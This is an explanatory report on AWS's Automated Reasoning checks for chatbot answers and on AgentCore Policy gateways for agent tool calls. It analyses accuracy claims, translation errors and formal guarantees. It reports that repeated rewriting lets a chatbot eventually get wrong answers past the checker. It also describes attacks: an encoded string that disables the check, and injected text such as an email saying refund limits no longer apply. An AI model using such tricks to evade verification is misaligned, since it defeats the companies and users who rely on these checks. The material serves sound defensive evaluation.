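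ARc also ignores text unrelated to the policy. For example, if the policy model covers only leave and a chatbot answers a question about leave correctly but adds bad tax advice, ARc marks the statement about leave as Valid and doesn't check the tax advice. AWS recommends that each policy model cover a single subject, and a guardrail can use at most two policy models, so one guardrail is unlikely to cover everything a general office assistant might discuss.

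AWS's sample code makes untranslated statements easy to overlook. When an answer gets several verdicts, the code reports the worst one as the overall result. TranslationAmbiguous and TooComplex rank as the worst, followed by Impossible, Invalid, Satisfiable, Valid and finally NoTranslations. Because NoTranslations ranks as better than Valid, an answer with one proved statement and one untranslated statement counts as Valid overall. Elsewhere, AWS tells developers to treat untranslated content as a warning signal, which anyone who copies the code unchanged will lose.

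Encoded text can disrupt the check more widely. Base64, a common encoding, turns the word "dogs" into `ZG9ncw==`. If any part of a submission is encoded, ARc may not evaluate the rest either, including sentences in ordinary English. An attacker who got a chatbot to add a short encoded string to its answers might therefore disable the check for all the surrounding text.

AWS adds that ARc does not protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text a language model reads. ARc checks whatever text it receives. If a planted sentence makes the chatbot write, "As a full-time employee with ten years' service, you may take leave," the models may well translate the false details as premises, and the conclusion follows from them. AWS recommends its content filters for such attacks.

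### What the application does with a verdict

ARc is part of a product called Guardrails, but AWS describes it as working in "detect mode only". It returns its findings without blocking anything, and the customer's application determines what happens next. The application could still show an Invalid answer to the user.

AWS recommends an action for each verdict. The application should show Valid answers to the user and have the chatbot rewrite Invalid ones, or block them if rewriting fails. For a Satisfiable answer, the application can add the missing condition, ask the user about it, or show the answer with a caveat. In the park example, it could ask whether the visitor is willing to buy credits. If a text is ambiguous or its premises are impossible, AWS suggests asking the user to clarify. For NoTranslations, AWS suggests, among other options, showing the answer without validation, so even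 an application that follows AWS's advice can show users answers that ARc has not proved.

AWS's sample chatbot combines these actions in a loop. It deals with the worst verdict first, by rewriting the answer or by asking the user up to five questions, and then submits the new version to ARc. If the user doesn't reply after a while, it continues without the information. AWS recommends stopping after two to five rounds and returning either a standard fallback message or the best answer so far with a warning.

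Each check adds an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds, according to An and colleagues, because AV has to call three language models. ARc can't start until the answer is complete, so it doesn't work with streaming, in which a chatbot displays its words as it produces them. A user whose answer needs several rounds of rewriting could wait for a minute or more.

AWS advises companies in regulated industries to log every check, including the question, the answer, the translation, the rules involved and the version of the policy model. An auditor could use the logged translation to repeat the solver's work exactly, but running the original text through ARc again might produce a different verdict, as it did for tecRacer.

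Developers can also leave ARc out by accident. With two of the interfaces that applications use to call models on Bedrock, ARc runs only if the developer has put special tags around the relevant text. Without the tags, the chatbot still answers and no error message appears. The only sign that ARc didn't run is that the `automatedReasoningPolicyUnits` counter in the response is 0.

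## What the 99% figure measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" for ARc at its general release in August 2025, and changed this to "verification accuracy" in a blog post about the launch. AWS repeated the claim in November 2025 and again in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), where it also promised "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". AWS doesn't define accuracy or identify the data behind the number in any of these announcements.

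The closest published result comes from the main experiment in An and colleagues' paper, where ARc scored 99.4% on a measure they call soundness. Its accuracy in the usual sense was 42.4%, and it recognised 14.9% of the correct answers. The paper came out three months after the first announcement, so AWS's number may have another source, but no other published figure for ARc supports it.

### How AWS tested ARc

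An and colleagues started with ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions about policy documents, where many answers are correct only under stated conditions. They took 391 human-labeled questions about 59 documents. The answer is correct in 377 cases, and in the other 14 the document doesn't answer the question.

Testing a checker requires wrong answers, so the team added 172 by altering correct ones. Suppose the correct answer is "Yes, if you have worked there for a year." Deleting the condition makes the answer incomplete, so the verdict should be Satisfiable. Changing "yes" to "no" makes it Invalid. Combining "yes" and "no" under the same condition makes the answer contradict itself, so the verdict should be Impossible. The resulting dataset, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 correct answers and 186 others, of which 112 are Invalid, 56 Satisfiable, 4 Impossible and 14 unanswerable.

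AWS's software generated the policy models, and nobody corrected them. ARc then checked each answer at its strictest setting, which requires three language models to agree on the translation. Because the models' output can vary between runs, the team ran all 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions. Any verdict other than Valid counted as a rejection.

| | Valid verdict | Any other verdict | Total |
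|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 (true positives, TP) | 962 (false negatives, FN) | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 (false positives, FP) | 548 (true negatives, TN) | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

### Five scores from the same counts

These four counts produce very different percentages, depending on what one divides by what.

| Measure | Formula | ARc's result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness rate | $1 - \frac{FP}{TP+FP+TN+FN}$ | 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4% |
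| False positive rate | $\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$ | 10/558 = 1.8% |
| Precision | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | 169/179 = 94.4% |
| Recall | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | 169/1,131 = 14.9% |
| Accuracy | $\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN}$ | 717/1,689 = 42.45% |

The soundness rate is 100% minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. It does not penalize ARc for failing to approve 962 correct answers. It is therefore neither accuracy nor recall, though most readers would probably take "accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean one of the two.

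The name "soundness rate" is also confusing, because soundness in logic is a property of a proof method, whereas this rate comes from counting mistakes in a sample, including translation mistakes. AWS obtained its 99.4% by running ARc on test questions and counting errors, which is the kind of testing that the company's announcement contrasts with ARc.

A checker can easily get a soundness rate in the high nineties by approving very few answers. One that rejected every answer would score 100%, because it would never approve a wrong one, but its recall would be zero and its accuracy 33.0%. One that approved every answer would still score 67.0%, since only a third of the answers in this dataset are wrong. If a checker approved 179 answers at random, as many as ARc did, about 59 of them would be wrong and its soundness rate would be 96.5%. ARc approved only 10 wrong answers, so its approvals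 are more reliable than random ones.

The soundness rate also depends on the chatbot. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers that the chatbot gives, then

$$\text{soundness rate} = 1 - w \times \text{false positive rate}.$$

In the test, $w$ was 33%. With the same false positive rate of 1.8%, ARc would score 99.9% on a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time and 98.4% on one that is wrong 90% of the time.

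Ten false approvals are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If all 1,689 decisions were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 98.9% to 99.7%, so the true rate could be slightly below AWS's target of 99%. The real uncertainty is larger, because each item appears three times and one badly translated policy could cause several errors.

### The case for counting false approvals

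An and colleagues designed the measure for companies that run chatbots in regulated industries. If a chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest, the company may have to honour the offer or face a complaint. An and colleagues describe low recall, which means that ARc withholds approval from many correct answers, as "more deferrals, not more failures". The company can have the chatbot rewrite an unapproved answer or pass the question to staff.

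The team considered precision, which measures how often a Valid verdict is correct. They chose the soundness rate after feedback from customers, who handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that a checker can improve its soundness rate by abstaining, and that the measure is incomplete without recall. The soundness rate is a sensible target for a safety check, provided that recall is reported with it.

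AWS's announcements give only one of these numbers and call it accuracy. Precision is more useful to someone who sees a Valid verdict on a particular answer. In the test, about one in 18 of ARc's approvals was wrong. Recall matters more to whoever pays for the reviews. Out of every 1,000 answers like those in the test, ARc would approve about 106, of which 6 would be wrong. The company would have to rewrite or review the other 894, even though 570 of them were correct.

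Deferring that many answers creates a lot of work for reviewers, and it may not stay safe. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) notes that ARc's caution would delay many valid answers for human review. He argues that, in programming, people who repeatedly settle such cases become the weakest link because they tend to accept whatever the AI proposes. Staff who review ARc's rejections could do the same, since nearly two-thirds of the rejected answers in the test were correct.

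### Language models as judges

A simpler alternative is to give a language model the policy, the question and the answer, and ask it whether the answer is correct. An and colleagues tested several such judges, all based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with published methods for detecting hallucinations and other systems that combine language models with logic. The table shows some of these systems and methods.

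| Method | Correct approvals | False approvals | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% |
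| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, span-level prompt | 798 | 85 | 95.0% | 90.4% | 70.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

Only ARc and LINC passed 99%. LINC made only one false approval, but it approved very little and failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 runs. ARc had 5 such failures.

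With only one translation, ARc performed about as well as three judges in agreement, with slightly higher soundness and slightly lower recall. Most of its lead over the judges therefore comes from requiring three translations to agree. That requirement prevented 17 false approvals but also blocked 148 correct ones, or about nine for each false approval prevented.

Compared with ARc, the judge with extended thinking approved 453 more correct answers and 39 more wrong ones. On these counts, ARc is the better choice only if a wrong approval does more harm than about 12 unnecessary rejections. But if it does more harm than about 17, a company would do better to reject every answer than to use ARc. For a chatbot that is wrong only 5% of the time, the two thresholds rise to roughly 110 and 160. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten wrong approvals and ignore the value of ARc's explanations.

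The judges' scores also depend heavily on their instructions. The team's prompt includes AWS's explanations of the seven verdicts and instructs the judge to choose one, so a judge that finds a correct answer slightly incomplete may choose Satisfiable, which counts as a rejection. With the same Claude model, one prompt from FACTS Grounding, a published set of prompts for checking answers against a document, reached twice the recall of the team's single judge but produced more than twice as many false approvals. Telling the judge how serious false approvals are might make it approve fewer answers, but the paper doesn't test this.

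Another experiment suggests that part of ARc's performance comes from clear rules, which help with or without a solver. In the first version of the paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) gave three judges the rules that AWS's software had extracted, in place of the original document. The judges' false approvals fell from 26 to 18 out of 1,566 decisions, and they approved 259 correct answers. On the same data, ARc did worse on both counts when it required two of three translations to agree, with 21 false approvals and 213 correct ones. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a similar system for reviewing contracts, also reports that a language model's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4% when it received a more explicit version of each rule.

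A solver still provides things a judge can't, such as a list of the rules behind a verdict and a proof that an auditor can repeat. These may justify using ARc even where a judge would score just as well.

### The first version of the paper, and stronger models

The version Bayless and colleagues published in November 2025 used a smaller dataset of 522 items, again with three runs each. ARc made 163 correct approvals and 13 false ones, which gives a soundness rate of 99.2%, precision of 92.6% and recall of 15.6%. The later results are similar, so the main finding doesn't depend on one batch of runs.

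The first version, though, defines soundness in words as the probability that content classified as valid really is valid. That is the definition of precision, but the formula beside it is for the soundness rate. A reader who relied on the words would have thought the precision was 99.2% when it was 92.6%. The first version also calls 99% soundness "unattainable" by existing approaches. The later version corrects the definition, adds LINC's 99.9% and removes the "unattainable" claim.

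Between the two versions, the team switched the judges from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the judge with extended thinking, the false positive rate fell from 15.4% to 8.8%, while recall fell only slightly, from 57.1% to 55.0%. The datasets differ slightly, but one new generation of models seems to have removed over 40% of the false approvals. Both models date from 2025. Much stronger ones have come out since, but no published test compares ARc with them.

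*Position* (2026), which favours combining neural networks with symbolic methods, argues that even strong learned verifiers accept too many wrong answers to meet a limit of 1%. If that limit applies to the share of wrong answers accepted, ARc's 1.8% would exceed it too. Stronger models should also help ARc, since it relies on them to translate language into logic. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, concludes that frontier reasoning models now achieve strong results at this task. Better translations would probably agree more often, which would raise ARc's recall. It is unclear whether ARc or the judges would gain more.

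### Rewriting answers until they pass

ARc's low recall matters less if a chatbot can use the feedback to repair its answers. To test this, An and colleagues collected policies from six businesses, corrected the policy models by hand and had a language model rewrite every answer that ARc didn't approve. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

How often answers could be corrected depended on their first verdict. Within five rounds, 83% of Invalid answers and 69% of Satisfiable ones became Valid. For these verdicts, ARc returns a broken rule or a missing condition, which the language model can use to correct the answer. Only 40% of NoTranslations answers, 25% of ambiguous ones and none of the Impossible ones became Valid. The team found that ambiguous and untranslated answers often require a change to the policy model, such as adding a missing variable, rather than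 a rewording of the answer.

ARc graded its own results here, so the 46% is a pass rate, not the share of correct answers. A second experiment, on the 522-item dataset, used other graders as well. Up to ten rounds of rewriting raised the number of answers that ARc approved from 55 to 123. Three Claude judges then assessed the final answers, and by their standard ARc's soundness rate was 89.9%. The remaining 10.1% is a share of all 522 answers, so about 53 approvals were false, or 43% of the 123. By the standard of the FACTS Grounding prompt, about 26% of the approvals were false. These graders also make mistakes, and the three judges are strict, so many of the disputed answers may be correct. Still, the experiment does not support a figure of 99% after rewriting.

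The best evidence for ARc comes from the 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable. After ten rounds, ARc had approved an answer to one of them. When the three judges supplied the feedback and decided what passed, they approved answers to nine, and a single judge approved answers to all 14. A lenient checker clearly works badly with a model that keeps trying until it passes, but repetition also increases the risk with a strict checker. If each attempt at a wrong answer had an independent 1.8% chance of approval, at least one of ten attempts would be approved about one time in six. Real attempts aren't independent, and useful feedback should improve later answers, but a soundness rate for single answers doesn't apply to a loop of repeated attempts.

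### Tests outside the research team

No independent benchmark of ARc appears to exist. Livshits discusses ARc's recall and cost but takes the figures from the paper, and tecRacer's trial with mythical creatures covered only a handful of questions. The altered dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't rerun AWS's experiment, but ARc and the original ConditionalQA are both available, so they could alter the dataset themselves.

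The result may also apply less well to a company's own documents. AWS says that ARc's results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy, and Bayless and colleagues describe the policies in ConditionalQA-logic as small and self-contained. On Ryanair's longer refund policy, human revision raised the soundness rate from 96.8% to 100%, but the 100% is based on only 18 answers that ARc should have rejected, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as 15%. The team also warns that its altered answers may not resemble the errors that language models make in practice. For example, a real chatbot might misread an exception or invent a fee, which is unlike deleting a condition.

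Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), in *VERAFI*, report a gain from adding ARc's rules to a system that answers questions about company accounts. Both work at AWS, so this isn't independent evidence. They used ARc's translation software to produce more than 80 rules, including one that defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets, and put them into the prompt of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. Factual correctness, as judged by another Claude model, rose from 90.4% to 94.7%. No solver checked the answers, so the result doesn't test ARc's verdicts.

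The paper's larger claim is that the full system achieved an 81% relative improvement over one that could only retrieve documents. Most of that gain came from giving the agent a calculator, a programming tool and web search. The test probably had only about 21 questions, since the recall and hit-rate scores for document retrieval are all multiples of 1/21. If so, the rules' contribution of 4.3 percentage points amounts to less than one question.

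There is evidence from outside Amazon for the general design. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) describes an IBM system in which a language model extracts the facts of a case and a solver applies the rules. The system works out answers itself instead of checking a chatbot's, and the IBM team measured the share of answers that were correct. On airline baggage fees, it got 94% to 100% right with three larger open-weight models, while the same models got at most 38% right when given the policy as a prompt. On income tax, the figures were 31% and at most 10%.

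The comparison probably overstates the solver's advantage. The prompted models averaged only about 65 tokens (word fragments) per answer on the baggage questions, which leaves little room to work through a sum, and none of them was a frontier model. The advantage also disappeared when the rules required judgement. On questions about whether workplace situations complied with a personnel policy, the system scored 93% to 97% and the prompted models 95% to 96%. Nair and colleagues explain that the language model has to make the judgement while it extracts the facts, so the solver has almost nothing to do.

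## Whether the logic says what the words meant

ARc and Greenlight both apply formal rules that a language model drafted from ordinary English. A company can learn about its own policy from the proofs only if the translation is faithful, meaning the formula is true in exactly the situations the sentence's writer had in mind.

A model might translate the rule "Refunds over \$500 need a manager's approval" as `(=> (>= refund 500) managerApproved)`, which also requires approval for a refund of exactly \$500. This is a translation error, because the formula differs from the sentence. A specification error occurs when the sentence differs from what its author intended. If the company wanted to stop any customer from receiving more than \$500 without approval, the rule doesn't achieve that, because an agent may pay out \$900 as two refunds of \$450. A perfect translation would preserve this error.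 The sentence may also be ambiguous. "Refund" could include or exclude the delivery charge, and no formula is correct until somebody decides which.

### Platzer's objection

In IEEE Spectrum, André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who works on safety proofs for physical systems such as trains and aircraft, raised objections to Greenlight. He said that people can never be sure a system has translated informal English correctly, and that the specification itself may be wrong.

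According to the objection about translation, a solver reasons only about formulas, but the rules that companies care about start out as English sentences, which have no exact definition of when they are true. Proving that a formula matches a sentence would require a second formula that captures the sentence exactly, so that the solver could compare the two. Someone would then have to show that the second formula captures the sentence, which is the same problem.

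Amazon researchers Acar and Goldweber (2026) acknowledge in *Safe Autoformalization* that no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence. This rules out a mathematical guarantee about the English rule, but translations may still usually be correct, and it may still be possible to measure how often they are wrong. The same limit applies when an expert writes the formula by hand, yet engineers have found formal methods useful for decades.

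Amazon's marketing tends to omit this distinction. AWS's *Prove it part 1* says of a "valid" verdict, "There is no confidence interval," although about one in 18 approvals was wrong in Amazon's own main test of ARc.

Platzer's point about specifications would stand even if translation were perfect. Byron Cook describes the problem well in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. He says the scariest failures are silent ones, in which a gap in the policy leaves an agent "technically authorised to do something its designers never intended". His claim that formal verification eliminates this risk is too strong. A solver can find the two \$450 refunds if somebody asks it to prove that no customer receives more than \$500 a day without approval. If nobody states that property, the solver will prove only that the agent obeys the rule as written.

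Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about code. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of checking. An Anthropic engineer had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software kit in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real, but say the exercise did not establish that the code was correct, because a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification. They still see a benefit in formalising, because it forces people and AI models to spell out their assumptions. A company that had to define "refund" for a solver might notice that it needed to say whether the delivery charge was included.

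### Why agreement between translators is not proof

To guard against mistranslation, Amazon lets people vet the rules and test them with ARc's tools. Greenlight also proposes rules for a team to compare and approve, according to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). A reviewer who knows the business may catch a specification error as well as a mistranslation. But the same article reports that developers need no expertise in automated reasoning, so many reviewers will presumably judge an English description of a rule rather than the formula.

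ARc's other safeguard is agreement between its three translating models. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct translation if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of three translators misreads 10% of sentences. If their errors are independent, all three misread the same sentence only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each translator's errors come from sentences that all three misread, they fail together on at least 5% of sentences, or 50 times as often. ARc's translators are language models, which learn from much of the same text. They also read the same variable descriptions, so a vague description can cause errors in all of them at once.

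AWS's test results suggest that shared errors matter. With a single translation, ARc wrongly approved 27 of the 558 answers it should have rejected, or 4.8%. If three translations failed independently at that rate, all three would fail together on about 0.01% of such answers, and the test would probably have contained no wrong approvals, but it contained ten. Some of these may come from mistakes in the rules, which agreement between the translators cannot reveal because all three rely on the same policy model.

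Asking one model several times has the same weakness. Acar and Goldweber asked a model each of their questions five times, and all five answers agreed in 86% of cases. They point out that this agreement measures whether the model is consistent, not whether it is right.

### Safe to enforce, safe to rely on

Acar and Goldweber, who did this work at AWS, look for a formula that can be wrong in only one direction, rather than one that matches the sentence exactly. The direction depends on how the formula will be used.

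Let $S$ be the intended meaning of a statement, $K$ the context, meaning the background facts that help to settle that meaning, and $A$ a candidate formula. Then

$$A \text{ is sufficient if } A \wedge K \models S, \qquad A \text{ is necessary if } S \wedge K \models A.$$

A formula must be sufficient if a company enforces it, meaning that it permits only what the author would have allowed, and necessary if somebody relies on it, meaning that it assumes no more than the author promised.

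The mistranslated refund rule is a sufficient condition for complying with the written rule, but not a necessary one. A gateway that demands approval for refunds of \$500 or more will needlessly hold up some \$500 refunds, but it will never let through a refund that the written rule forbids. The same error is harmful in ARc, which uses its rules as premises, so they must be necessary conditions. With this formula in its policy model, ARc would wrongly mark the answer "Your \$500 refund needs a manager's approval" as Valid.

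### The payment example

Acar and Goldweber illustrate the method with the statement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes four formulas for it. Three of them involve mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection present certificates.

| Candidate | What every request must have |
|---|---|
| TLS + token | Mutual TLS and a signed token that permits payments |
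| TLS + address | Mutual TLS and an approved network address |
| TLS | Mutual TLS |
| Credentials | Any valid credentials, such as a key, token or certificate |

A solver checks which candidates entail which others. Both combinations entail TLS, and TLS entails Credentials, but neither combination entails the other. These results form an entailment graph, with arrows from stronger formulas to weaker ones: TLS + token → TLS → Credentials, and TLS + address → TLS. No step so far has used the meaning of "authenticated".

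The software then searches the graph downwards for the weakest formula that is still sufficient. Suppose $A$ is sufficient and an arrow leads from it to the weaker formula $B$. Everything that $B$ allows is either something $A$ already allowed, and so acceptable, or one of the extra cases $B \wedge \neg A$. Hence $B$ is sufficient exactly when

$$(B \wedge \neg A) \wedge K \models S.$$

The solver works out the extra cases, and a language model judges whether they satisfy the English statement. Acar and Goldweber call the model in this role an entailment oracle. An upward search finds the strongest necessary formula in a similar way. It starts from a weak formula that the statement entails, and at each arrow the oracle judges whether the statement also entails $B \rightarrow A$, the part that the stronger formula adds.

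In one context, the service handles card payments on an open network, where some legitimate requests come from unapproved addresses. It must also comply with the card industry's security standard, which Acar and Goldweber describe as requiring proof of authorisation for payments. The solver rules out TLS + address because it contradicts the facts about the network, so the downward search starts at TLS + token. Weakening this to TLS would allow requests without a payment token, so the oracle rejects it and the search stops. The upward search goes from Credentials through TLS to TLS + token. Both searches end at the same formula, so the context determines what "authenticated" means.

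In another context, the only background fact is that regulation demands at least two independent layers of authentication. Both combinations are now sufficient, and neither can be weakened to TLS, which is a single layer. The upward search climbs from Credentials to TLS and stops, because the statement doesn't determine what the other layer should be. The region between the two results is what Acar and Goldweber call the ambiguity residue:

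$$\text{residue} = N \wedge \neg W \wedge K,$$

where $N$ joins the strongest necessary formulas with "and", and $W$ joins the weakest sufficient ones with "or". Here it covers services in which every request uses mutual TLS, some request lacks a payment token, and some request, not necessarily the same one, comes from an unapproved address. The residue suggests a question for the author: must the other layer be a token or an approved address, or would any independent layer do?

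In this example, the oracle seems wrong to accept that "authenticated" entails mutual TLS. On the stated facts, a service could also provide two independent layers by requiring a signed token and an approved address, without mutual TLS. A customer who relied on the oracle's conclusion would be assuming more than the service guarantees.

### What the guarantee assumes

Acar and Goldweber give a computer-checked proof in Lean that the method is safe if the oracle is sound, meaning that every entailment it accepts holds. If the oracle wrongly rejects a step, the search stops early and returns a formula that is stricter than necessary or guarantees less than it could. Only a wrong acceptance can make the result unsafe, however poor the candidates are, because a search that finds nothing sufficient should report that it found nothing.

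Nobody has proved that the oracle is sound, so the theorem does not refute Platzer. It replaces one large question, whether this formula means what the sentence means, with several smaller ones about how two formulas differ. These are probably easier for a model to answer and for a person to inspect.

The software also assumes, without asking the oracle, that the strongest candidates are sufficient, a shortcut the theorem does not cover. Acar and Goldweber print the log of one case in which this matters. The statement requires certain cloud servers to be "Nitro-based", meaning they run on a particular kind of AWS hardware, and to sit in a suitable network. Of two candidates, only the stronger one requires the server type to be filled in. The oracle sensibly rejects weakening the rule, and the stronger candidate stays in the sufficient set. But as the log describes it, that candidate would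 accept a server of any type, including one that isn't Nitro-based.

### How well the graph worked

For the main experiment, Acar and Goldweber collected 64 safety rules for AWS resources, such as storage and databases. In 44 cases, all the candidate formulas were logically equivalent, so an expert judged only the other 20. The team also tested acceptable and unacceptable configurations on AWS to confirm what each rule allows.

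| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same oracle without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

One of the 20 rules requires all methods in a web interface to have logging switched on. Four of the ten candidates required every method to have logging, which is trivially true if there are no methods. Three also required there to be at least one method. Majority vote selected the lenient version. The graph selected the strict version, which was correct because AWS treats an interface without logging as a violation. The residue was the case with no methods, which is where the two versions differ.

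Majority vote was therefore unsafe in 25% of the disputed cases, but this does not estimate how often ARc fails. Majority vote always picks a formula, even one that only four in ten candidates support, whereas ARc requires unanimity by default and would report an ambiguity. The unanimity requirement also applies only to questions and answers, and Acar and Goldweber were translating rules. The 44 cases in which every candidate agreed would be better evidence about unanimity, but the published accuracy figures exclude them.

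The comparison without the graph tests whether the small questions help. The same model judged each candidate as a whole, and the software returned the weakest one that passed. A perfect oracle would give the same result either way, but the model approved unsafe formulas in five cases and rejected everything in six, although the expert's formula was always among the candidates. In three cases it inconsistently approved a weak formula and rejected a stronger one that entails it. This is good evidence that models judge small differences better than whole formulas. Part of the gap, however, comes from the shortcut, because a search that assumes its starting point is sufficient can never reject every candidate.

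A much simpler rule, always choosing the strongest candidate, might have been just as safe, but the comparison doesn't include it. Any formula stronger than a sufficient one is also sufficient, so in each of the 20 cases at least one of the strongest candidates must have been safe to enforce. Where there was only one strongest candidate, the rule would have worked. The graph would probably still have an advantage, since the strongest candidate may block configurations that the author would accept, whereas the graph's choice matched the expert's in 18 cases. With only 20 cases, a method with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

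A larger study used 152 statements with competing translations, many of them altered versions of the original rules. A language model reviewed the graph's choices and flagged 13, which the team then inspected by hand. In three, the oracle had wrongly accepted a step, so the chosen formula was unsafe. In the other ten, no candidate was sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count those ten as abstentions and report that the method was safe in at least 149 of 152 cases, or 98%. But the software returned a formula in all ten instead of abstaining, and the team discovered the problem by hand. A company running the same software would have received at least 13 inadequate formulas, about 9% of the total.

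Acar and Goldweber call the three oracle errors a lower bound because the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates, acted as the oracle and did the review. If it misread a statement in all three roles, nobody would have noticed. They also tested the oracle directly on the 20 expert-judged cases, replacing each English statement with the expert's formula so that a solver could check the oracle's work. Of 30 steps that the oracle had accepted, 22 were correct, one was wrong, and the solver could not decide the other seven because some of the relevant facts existed only in English.

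### Learned verifiers and round-trip translation

Another approach is to train a model to recognise bad translations. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly et al., 2026), a collaboration between Case Western Reserve University and AWS, concentrates on errors that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. For example, $x > 5$ and $x < 5$ mean different things, but a solver reports that each can be true. A check based only on this verdict gives both formulas the same score, so it cannot identify the correct translation. Further tests, such as setting $x$ to 7, could distinguish the formulas, but somebody has to include such a test.

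Singh and colleagues trained their verifier on problems that already had a reference formula $R$. A solver labelled each candidate $A$ as correct if neither $A \wedge \neg R$ nor $R \wedge \neg A$ could be true, which means the two formulas are equivalent. The verifier is a language model trained to answer "Yes" or "No" when shown only the English problem and the candidate. Its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data consisted of 2,591 translations by language models and 732 formulas that the team had deliberately corrupted, for instance by flipping a comparison or reversing an implication.

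The team measured AUROC, which is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct translation higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On 950 translations, of which 260 were wrong, the verifier reached 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote among five translations. Some of the test problems had appeared in the training data, but the verifier still scored 0.955 without them. Training on deliberately corrupted formulas made little difference, since a version trained without them scored 0.956.

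In round-trip translation, a model turns the formula back into English, and software compares the result with the original sentence. Singh and colleagues tested a 2026 version by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett alongside their own type of verifier on a separate set of 488 translations. The round-trip method scored 0.578, not much better than guessing, while the verifier scored 0.950. Translating back into English may blur details that matter here, such as the difference between "over" and "at least". But Singh and colleagues were testing a competing method on errors that their own system was trained to find, so round trips may do better elsewhere.

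A learned verifier gives a probability-like score with no guarantee in either direction, so a company would have to choose a threshold that balances missed errors against false alarms. An entailment graph does give a guarantee, but one that depends on its oracle. The verifier also learns what counts as a correct translation from the reference formulas. If a sentence has two reasonable readings and the reference captures only one, the verifier learns to reject the other.

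### Questions for the author

More accurate translation doesn't resolve an ambiguous sentence, so somebody has to ask what the author meant. ARc's competing readings of an ambiguous answer can prompt such a question, and the ambiguity residue could do the same for rules. The residue was empty in 13 of the 20 disputed cases, so the two searches had settled on a single meaning. In the other seven, the solver couldn't determine whether it was empty because the context was in English. More candidates or more context can only shrink the residue, so it may prompt an unnecessary question, but an empty residue is reliable, again provided that the oracle is sound. Acar and Goldweber have not yet tested whether questions based on the residue help people clarify their rules.

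Companies may not have the answers ready. The analyst Frank Dickson told CBINEWS that most corporate policies exist in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or as exceptions that nobody wrote down. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, said that the security, legal, communications and finance departments all need a say in the rules.

A company could answer every question about the \$500 rule and still miss the problem with the two \$450 refunds. The questions come from differences between translations of the sentence, so if every translation treats each refund separately, no question will be about a customer's total.

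## Proving limits on what an AI agent may do

A chatbot's answer is free text, so ARc needs language models to translate it before a solver can start work. An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. Each has a name, fields and values. An agent that wants to pay a customer \$450 might send this:

`IssueRefund(customer: "C17", order: "8841", amount: 450)`

A program can compare 450 with a limit of 500 without interpreting any English. The company still has to translate its written rules into logic and may make mistakes, but it does the translation before the agent starts work and has time to review it. Amazon's tools can therefore offer more certainty about an agent's actions than about a chatbot's answers.

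### Why the rules sit outside the agent

An agent instructed in its prompt to "never refund more than \$500" would probably obey most of the time, but that instruction is only one of many texts that influence the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that language models don't reliably distinguish commands from data. If a customer wrote "refund limits no longer apply" in an email, the agent might act on it. AWS advises developers to treat the model as untrusted, and warns that such attacks can get past alignment training as well as prompts.

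The model can't move money by itself, though. It produces text, which ordinary software turns into a tool call. In AWS's AgentCore, calls to remote tools then pass through a gateway, where AgentCore Policy checks each one against the company's rules. The email may still persuade the agent to request \$5,000, but the gateway will block the call. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, writes that rules in the gateway hold "no matter what the agent does".

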